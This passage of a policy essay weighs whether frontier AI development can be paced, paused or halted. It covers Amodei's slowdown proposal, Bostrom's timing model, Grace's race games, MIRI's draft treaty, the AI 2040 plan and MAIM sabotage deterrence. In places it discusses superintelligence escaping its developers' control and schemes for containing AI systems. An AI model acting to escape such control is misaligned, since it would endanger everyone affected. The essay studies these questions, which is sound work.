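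Amodei also wrote in the November essay that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Its rivals would presumably carry on. If Anthropic would stop anyway, it must think it should not build some technologies even if others will.

The more important problem for pacing is the size of the American lead. According to Parekh, Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If China keeps its pace, it will draw level once their total delay equals their lead, whether they stop or only slow down.

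A lead of 6 to 12 months therefore cannot supply the extra year or two that Amodei wants, except at the bottom of his range. The rest has to come from slowing China. In the December post, he expects China to be slowed by export controls on chips, better security at AI laboratories, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He also expects China to slow itself somewhat because AI threatens the Communist Party, and he hopes for some negotiated restraint, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and bans on the worst military uses.

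Only the last of these measures needs China's agreement, which makes the plan more realistic than a global pause. But the measures may conflict. Chinese experts already suspected in September that Amodei's call to slow down was a way to keep America ahead, and chip controls that held China back would give them more reason to think so.

### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure disease and ageing, so some of those who die during a delay might have been saved. On this view, humanity might do well to wait until it can build superintelligence more safely, but not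 for too long.

His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. If it is never launched, people have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

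Bostrom then allows for a delay during which safety work lowers the risk. The best delay in years, when it is above zero, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). The formula gives these delays:

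| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is unnecessary if safety work reduces the risk quickly, and it can be pointless if safety work is very slow, because many people would die while the risk barely changed. At a starting risk of 50%, the longest delay in the table comes when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

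Even after that 9.4-year delay, the launch would have about a 19% chance of killing everyone. Another year of safety work would then lower that risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during the year would reduce people's chance of reaching the long life that follows a successful launch by about the same amount. The model balances these two quantities and counts a death from old age and a death in an extinction as equal losses.

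In later versions, Bostrom adds improvements in the quality of life, a discount for benefits far in the future, and an aversion to gambling with one's life. These change the dates but not the general pattern. More importantly, he stops treating safety progress as steady. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns.

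A pause is therefore most valuable just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. For many of the initial risk levels he considers, the best pause lasts months or a few years, and it can be worth speeding up beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

Bostrom and Amodei agree that time is worth more once researchers have dangerous systems to study, but they may disagree about whether that point has arrived. Amodei wants to slow down now, before models reach critical levels, while Bostrom would hurry to AGI first. Competition makes Bostrom's pause difficult, because the developer would have just built the most valuable system in the world and its rivals would be close behind. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader using its lead to take precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. If American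 and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might both agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early could discredit a later one. Work could move underground or into the military, and some parties to an agreement could cheat. If researchers kept improving chips and algorithms during the pause, AI could leap forward when it ended. A short pause could become a permanent ban.

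The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds all this reckless. He mainly objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although much of Bostrom's earlier work concerned the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish a case for rushing and then say he was only working out what one moral view implies.

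Häggström also thinks the calculation ignores what people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

Bostrom replies to some of these objections in his paper. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. On preferences, he argues that people may misjudge their own interests or hold different beliefs about the risk. He thinks people's concern for their relatives roughly cancels out, since the young care about the old as well as the reverse. That argument does not address concern for people not yet born, and he offers no reply about consent.

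Short delays look best in Bostrom's 2026 analysis because it counts only existing people. Someone who also cares about future generations would see extinction as a far greater loss and would usually accept a longer delay to avoid it. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best on that view if they lowered the risk of extinction. His 2026 numbers help show that delay harms people now alive, but they are a poor guide to how large a risk of extinction humanity should accept.

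### Shaping needs coordination too

Proposals to shape AI may run into the same difficulty as proposals to halt it. A company that tests its models for longer or moves researchers to safety work slows down, and rivals that don't do the same gain on it. Shaping the technology would slow a company less than stopping would, but even a small loss of speed gives it a reason to wait for its rivals to act first.

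In the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, continuing beat holding back by 1 point whatever the rival did. If a milder measure lowers a company's payoff by only 0.1 points, the company still does better by skipping it, but any side benefit worth more than 0.1, perhaps in customers or recruits, is enough to change its choice. A full halt would need a side benefit worth more than 1 point.

Anthropic, for example, has promised since November not to use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. It made this promise alone, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a 14-day wait uses up at most about a sixth of its lead, while a 90-day wait could use up all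 of it. Other research continues during the wait, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

Shaping measures differ a lot in how much agreement they need.

| Measure | Cost to whoever adopts it | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Pays for itself, at least in part | None |
| Fixing faults that customers notice | Pays for itself | None |
| Funding vaccines, sensors and cyberdefence | Money | None |
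| Admitting outside evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time | None |
| Moving researchers to safety work | Some speed | None, but rivals gain |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before using new models for research | More speed | Competing companies, or a law that binds them |
| Limits on capability | Possibly the lead | Every country with capable developers |

Safety measures pay for themselves when the people at risk are also the customers. After three Comet jets crashed within a year of entering service, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen uses this case to explain that markets reward safety well when a danger is immediate and obvious to the buyer, and poorly when it is slow, hard to measure or falls on other people. A chatbot that gives bad answers loses customers, but buyers barely notice a small chance that a future system escapes control, a risk that falls on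 everyone.

Security is a better case, because a company that protects its models from thieves also protects its lead. Anthropic said its recent delay had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But the delay also had a competitive downside. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

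Some actors take safety measures that competition discourages. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better tools for detecting misuse. These steps are evidence that a company can do something by itself. But they are recent, and Amodei presents them as experiments, so they are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a rival overtook it.

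Governments have more freedom. A state can pay for vaccines, and they will work whether or not China does the same. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes speeding up technologies that help society withstand disruption from AI, and working on verification so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. One country can fund verification research alone, and it could make later restraint easier for everyone.

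A government can also solve the collective-action problem among its own companies. The argument that nobody can stop a technology depends on nobody being able to bind all the rivals, but a legislature can bind those within its borders. If American law required every frontier company to wait 90 days, none would fall behind another American company by waiting. The problem would remain between countries, however, because the American companies could all fall behind China, and 90 days is a large part of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

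The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's emphasis on democratic coordination. It argues that if the risks are as large as he says, a single coalition cannot govern them, and it calls for a United Nations process on verification before the next major leap in capability. Such a process would be harder to arrange than an American law, but the need for it follows from Amodei's own account of the danger.

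Nielsen thinks a ban can be useful even if some people break it, just as the locks on his house are worth having although they would not stop a determined burglar. Advocates of shaping sometimes disagree, saying that shaping is worthwhile even if it only partly succeeds, but that a ban is useless unless everyone obeys it. Nielsen thinks public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential, mostly by making them expensive to develop. In the virus example, a ban that some people broke but that still delayed the virus by two years would prevent as many expected deaths as a vaccine that came two years sooner.

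Bans therefore belong within differential development, since Bostrom's definition includes slowing dangerous technologies as well as speeding up protective ones. Someone could oppose a halt on all AI and still want to ban a particular kind of system or experiment. But a person who thinks competition makes every ban hopeless should also expect little from other attempts to slow dangerous technologies, and would be left mainly with Buterin's approach of building defences faster.

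That may work well against viruses and cyberattacks, but it is much less certain to work against a superintelligence that its developer cannot control. Bostrom warned in 2002 that for some technologies "even a single breach could be terminal", so an imperfect ban on them would only delay the danger. Amodei answers that carefully built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. This requires the careful developers' systems to be good enough to stop the careless ones, so the careful developers must not fall far behind.

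## The case that a halt is possible, by treaty or by compulsion

People who want their own country to lead in AI and people who want to shape how AI arrives both expect somebody to build it. Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear AI had accepted this far too easily. She had watched colleagues spend 15 years trying to design a superintelligence good enough to trust with the world. When that proved hard and somebody suggested not building the dangerous kind at all, they answered that this would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace thought it odd to call coordination hopeless while calling the design of a trustworthy superintelligence merely difficult.

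### Is it a race?

The case for carrying on usually starts from an arms race, and Grace tested that starting point with some simple games. Two players have ten units of wealth each. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Building is then better whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Grace next supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. The expected payoffs, with A's first, become:

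| | B passes | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B passes, A gets 0 for passing and −1 for building. If B builds, A gets −10 for passing and −6 for building. Each player now does best by copying the other, so this is a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

With the same payoffs, the game changes as the chance of destruction, p, rises. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20p, which is negative once p exceeds 45%. If the rival builds, building yields −1 − 10p and not building yields −10, so building is better until p reaches 90%. The players are therefore in an arms race when p is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each wants to do what the other does, and above 90% neither should build even if the other will.

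Grace says she made the numbers up, including an important one that makes extinction no worse for a player than being robbed. If a player considers extinction ten times worse, the lower limit drops from 45% to about 8%, while the upper limit stays at 90%. A player who puts the risk at 10% would then hold back if sure that the rival would too, and build otherwise. In this game, players want an agreement at a much lower level of risk than it would take to make them stop alone.

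Grace found cases where a player does better by holding back, even against a rival who is already racing. In one of her models, each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of what it learns about safety also protects the other player. Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts no effort into safety. A player who puts all its effort into safety is certain to lose the race but still gets the best result available, because losing to a rival with half-adequate safety is better than winning with none. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, and Grace doubts that the models are very good. She uses them to show that the best choice isn't obvious, which seems fair.

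She also objects that people ask only what the United States should do. If the United States would accept a slowdown but fears that China would not, China is in an excellent position to propose one.

### Who would have to agree?

Coordination does not always require a treaty that every country is tempted to break. Grace points out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, which nobody has to enforce because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If powerful AI would probably kill its builders, good information about that danger might achieve much of what a treaty would. Social disapproval can also help, as it does with clothes that nobody would now dare to wear in the street.

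She guessed that convincing the ten most important AI lab leaders would produce "a decent slow-down", though she added that she had little evidence for this.

Some of those leaders were worried well before Grace wrote. In 2015 Sam Altman of OpenAI called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in 2017 Elon Musk, later of xAI, called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei have also said that AI could endanger humanity. All four are rich and well connected, and they could presumably contact one another and ask for a meeting with the Chinese leadership. Some advocates of a halt therefore ask what prevents them from arranging one. Part of the answer is that a chief executive's power depends largely on investors, who supply money because they expect growth, and on a board, which can replace an executive who stops delivering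 it. Agreement among the four might start a halt, but they would need their investors' support, or a law, to sustain it.

Another difficulty is that more people must agree as time passes. Grace quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected that if the most careful laboratories backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought five more actors would have the capability within two years of the first.

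Grace replied that a delay of a year or two could be worth a lot. One year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be spent on something useful. Governments change, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also suspected that regulation and public distaste often cause delays of much more than two years. This is a good argument for a pause, but it doesn't show whether anyone could maintain a halt for decades as the number of capable actors grew.

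Grace thinks that belief in inevitability is itself harmful, because people with this "can't do attitude" stop looking for ways to succeed. She also notices that people tend to treat any pressure, however slight, as irresistible, and so dismiss a rule that misses one project as worthless and a temporary halt as pointless. Economic forces are often weaker than that. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial disease was killing around 300,000 Americans a year.

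She could "go either way" on whether any particular attempt to slow AI in the near term is wise, but she shows that people had dismissed the idea without thinking it through. She does not set out terms for an actual halt, but later proposals do.

### A statement without an enforcer

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on its safety and strong public support. It therefore asks for a pause rather than a halt. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

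The people who signed the call to ban AI superintelligence disagree about nearly everything else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, adds Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Mark Beall, who told Congress that the United States was in two races with China, also signed.

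The institute published a poll alongside it. According to Hardin's announcement, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone may want more regulation and still want to get there first. The 64% figure is better evidence, since it shows that a majority supported a halt until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and controllable.

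The statement does not say who would impose the prohibition or what would happen to a country that ignored it. Its stated purpose, which Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. That has some value in a trust dilemma, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to, because each country can see public opposition in the other. But Beijing can infer little about what the Pentagon will do from a retired admiral's signature.

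### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So their agreement starts with those two countries and aims to bind all the others.

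The limits are on compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Scher and colleagues measure compute by counting the arithmetic operations used in training.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10²² operations, up to those limits | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
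| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The ban's limit is lower than the amount of computation developers already use to train some models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers worldwide had trained between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models.

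The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need around a week to perform 10²² operations. They would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴, so anyone training in secret on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would remain far from the frontier. Countries would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it into a declared facility.

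This only works if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, and the sixteen chips could train it in three days without anyone's permission. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific uses could continue. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but say they see no other way to keep the rest of the agreement working.

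An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with only the United States and China as members at first. In an emergency, a technical body beneath it could tighten the limits immediately, but either country could veto the change, and it would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

Enforcement begins with sanctions, visa bans, and export controls against countries outside the agreement. If those fail, any member may take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it has signed. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The member must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

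A country may leave the treaty with twelve months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and after leaving it can still be attacked. These terms go well beyond what Scher and colleagues found in earlier treaties, and they remove the main reason for leaving, because a country that left would not regain the freedom to build.

These terms are much tougher on other countries than on the United States and China, which run the Council. Its decisions need consensus, including a decision to inspect a suspicious site, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block a finding that an American air strike was unjustified. Each would have to rely on its own spies, and ultimately its own weapons, to make the other comply. That is probably unavoidable in a treaty between nuclear powers, but premise 4 still holds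 where it matters most, because no outside authority would bind the two countries.

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025, and they offer a staged version that starts with declarations and transparency. They hope leaders will act once they understand the risk, since a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other industry. But many people inside the industry already give figures like that, so understanding the danger is evidently not enough to bring about a halt. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and has kept building. Musk has indicated that he takes part because others would go ahead without him.

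A treaty signed today would also probably need stricter terms than MIRI's draft. The draft mostly controls training because, in August 2025, running an existing model seemed unlikely to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. Scher and colleagues warned that if AI systems became able to do a substantial share of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people run them too, which needs more invasive inspection. Amodei says AI systems have been helping to build their successors since about the summer of 2026.

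### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year a future in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan's six authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only delay it so that the world is ready.

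*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States proposes a joint regime to China in the late 2020s. The two countries take control of new AI chips at the few factories able to make them, trace existing chips through customer records and power use, and move them all to data centres that both can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5% of the world's AI chips.

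Development then continues under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as able as the best human experts, keep these systems inside heavily guarded data centres, and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are confident in the results, the two countries move on to superintelligence. In this report's terms, this is pacing with a pause near the end.

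The contributor gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, as recent arms-control treaties have. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might use them to gain a decisive advantage after a decade or more. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a computer of the size a university might own can train a dangerous system, no government can be sure of what another is hiding. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics also remain possible in the meantime, and safe AI might help prevent them.

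In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues disagree with nearly all of this. They think alignment could take decades, and they call relying on early human-level systems to solve it "an irresponsible gamble", since those systems may be neither trustworthy nor controllable. The AI Futures Project thinks a deal would be lucky to last for decades. Both could be right, in which case the world would need more time than any agreement could provide. Even Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of somebody else's secret project and the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

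The AI Futures Project argues that China would sign a deal because it has the same fears as everyone else and is also behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. That is plausible, but the same reasoning makes it harder to explain why America would sign, because the leader gives up more in a tie. The scenario deals with this by assuming that America makes only good decisions, so it gives a reasonable picture of how a deal could work but much weaker evidence that anyone would make one. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary on the scenario, predicts that the hardest part to negotiate will be the cap on industry, which limits growth in the countries' robots and computing power to a factor of four each year.

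Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

### A world that can say no

Both plans keep some compulsion in reserve, and MIRI's would allow members to bomb a data centre in a country that never signed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considers how much compulsion the world might eventually need. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for technologies that help, or grey, for those that do moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and we cannot put a ball back.

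Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret, but students would work it out. Governments could also confiscate batteries and glass, but some would remain. He thinks that even the optimistic version of this story ends with abandoned cities, informants and summary executions. We avoided this outcome because bombs happen to need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

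Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve problems between states when their vital interests are at stake, and people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

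Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. The Next Web (2019) lists the four remedies he considers if it is true: restricting technology, changing the range of human motives, very effective policing, and effective global governance. General protection would require much stronger policing and governance, and for some technologies that means watching everyone in the world in real time.

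Critics have questioned how much of this we need. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we may not need to assume technology will keep developing. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns of the downsides of relying too much on governance.

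For AI, the kind of authority a halt needs depends mainly on how cheap training becomes. While training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a halt has to bind only a few governments and the companies under them, and nobody has to monitor people at home. If training gets a hundred or a thousand times cheaper, the problem starts to resemble that of the bomb made from glass and a battery, and enforcing a halt would mean searching ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say that this might not be possible and would certainly be undesirable. This is a large part of why they want to restrict research, and why the AI Futures Project wants to finish within a couple of decades.

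An authority able to enforce a permanent halt would itself be dangerous. Bostrom's singleton could stop development because it would have no outside competitor, but this also means that nobody outside could overthrow it or show its subjects a better way to live. If it became tyrannical, it might stay that way for a very long time.

Even MIRI's more limited system has worrying parts. Governments would track where AI researchers work, foreign officials would interview them, and a footnote raises the possibility of treating deliberately pursuing superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history with hardly any public oversight.

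That is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is a long way off, the monitoring would restrict people's freedom for many years before it prevented anything. If nobody could control superintelligence, it would not give power to a small group, and the case for the treaty would rest only on the risk of extinction. The draft's one real safeguard is that its two leading states can veto each other. A council that deadlocks so easily would struggle to rule the world as a tyrant, but it might also fail to act against a violation by one of its own members.

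### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also stop each other without agreeing on anything. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote a strategy for this with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), predicts that any state bidding for dominance through AI would provoke others to wreck the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

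A rival has reason to act whether the leading state's project succeeds or fails. If the leading state builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival's survival depends on that state's goodwill, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rival could start by secretly degrading training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks and finally attack the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that such sabotage is fairly easy and that the world is already close to this situation. They don't expect voluntary pauses by companies to change much.

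This matches what Katzke and Futerman predicted about a race to superintelligence. They saw the likely attack as a reason not to start the race, while Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of an attack will be enough without anyone carrying it out.

The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs as an outside enforcer would. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a side got 4 for continuing while its rival held back and 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose successful sabotage would cut the 4 to 1. Continuing then yields 4 − 3s on average, where s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, so a side whose rival holds back does better by holding back too if s is above one third. Sabotage that would succeed only slightly more than a third of the time can therefore deter a government that calculates this way, but it will usually fail if the government goes ahead anyway.

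Under MAIM, AI development would continue in general. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete hard on military and commercial AI, and to sabotage only projects that threaten to upset the balance of power. Those projects are hard to identify because AI improves gradually, and a large training run for a commercial product looks much like one intended to give a state control over its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the problems without a clean technical solution. Drawing the line too early would start a conflict over a commercial product, and drawing it too late would leave the attacker facing the system it feared.

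Their remedies are to communicate in advance which actions would bring which responses, to make data centres more transparent, and to build them away from cities. Building them away from cities would save lives in a strike, but it would also make a strike easier to order. Scher and colleagues considered requiring this in their treaty but left it out, partly because many data centres are already near cities.

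MAIM is also in tension with good security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that mutual deterrence could slow both sides down, whereas a race would speed them up. But they point out that covert sabotage may stop working as AI improves surveillance and companies protect themselves better against cyberattack. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which they call a dangerously unstable situation. Companies have good reason to protect their models from theft, but under MAIM each improvement in that protection could remove an option short of war.

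A treaty could reduce some of these dangers. MIRI's draft contains much the same threat of sabotage, but it sets numerical limits for what would trigger it, so states don't have to guess what their rivals will tolerate. It also requires the attacker to say when it will stop.

### Slowing a rival through its chips

Export controls are a milder form of compulsion, and the only one here that governments openly use against a leading rival today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls work because few companies can design or manufacture such chips. China can still develop AI, but with less hardware.

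Controls on chips alone would delay a capable developer but not stop it. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A developer restricted to a third of its rival's compute could therefore match the rival's present systems in about a year by waiting for better methods, and one restricted to a tenth could do so in about two years. Stopping the developer would also require freezing the methods, and export licences cannot restrict ideas that researchers publish or work out for themselves.

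US controls have at most delayed China. Scher and colleagues put China about six months behind in late 2025, and in November 2026 Amodei put the American lead at 6 to 12 months. In August 2025, after three years of controls, DeepSeek's V3 was near the state of the art, with a smaller training run than OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. This shows that the controls have not kept China far from the frontier, but not how much further along China would be without them. Washington has also loosened the rules along the way, and the gap partly reflects differences in money and talent, and the ease of copying a leader. These figures therefore don't justify crediting the controls with the whole lead, or dismissing them because the lead is short.

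Export controls may also weaken themselves, because a country that cannot buy chips has a reason to make its own. In China, Huawei already designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, and the United States cannot withhold chips that China makes itself. Domestic production would also complicate a future treaty, because the plans from MIRI and the AI Futures Project both depend on a supply chain small enough to monitor. With chip industries on both sides, a treaty would require China to admit inspectors to its own factories, whereas American rules can now control much of the supply from outside China.

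The effect on trust could be worse. Chinese experts already suspect that American talk of slowing down is a way to stay ahead, and a country that expects its rival to use any agreement against it will not hold back in a trust dilemma. Supporters of controls can answer that pressure encourages negotiation. On the AI Futures Project's reasoning, China would accept a tie because it is losing, and controls help keep it behind. That works only if China believes the offer of a tie is sincere.

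MIRI's draft agreement would instead apply export controls to countries that stay outside it, while members may keep and use advanced chips under inspection. China could then escape the controls by accepting the same limits as the United States. In return, the United States would have to give up its lead, which most American supporters of the present controls want those controls to protect.

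## When is restraint in a competitor's own interest?

Sabotage and export controls are meant to make racing less rewarding for a rival. They would matter less if the rival already did better by holding back. Premise 3 of the six-step argument rules this out, since it holds that each rival gains by continuing, no matter what the others do. Economists, philosophers and policy researchers have tested that premise with formal models. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, but the models show which assumptions the premise needs.

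### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

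A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 in a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra risk costs it something only if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n with n teams, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, at s = μ/(en), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more. With μ at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

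| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Nothing | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | Nothing | 90% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Nothing | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | Nothing | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's capability | 83% |

Extra teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, so it bears less of the danger it adds. Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Knowledge raises it because a leader that can see the runner-up limits its safety to the size of its lead; with any more, a rival that took no precautions would overtake it. The average lead between two teams is about 0.17, so the leader's average safety is also about 0.17, compared with 0.25 when both teams are ignorant.

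However, adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

In the fourth row, which is the most relevant to premise 3, enmity is 0.25 and both teams take every precaution without any agreement. Enmity is the ratio of what a team loses by coming second to what it loses in a disaster, so it can be low because the teams are friendly or because the disaster would be terrible. But no team in this model can decline to build, so the model shows only when competitors would be careful, which is easier than showing when they would stop.

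### How a shared catastrophe changes the game

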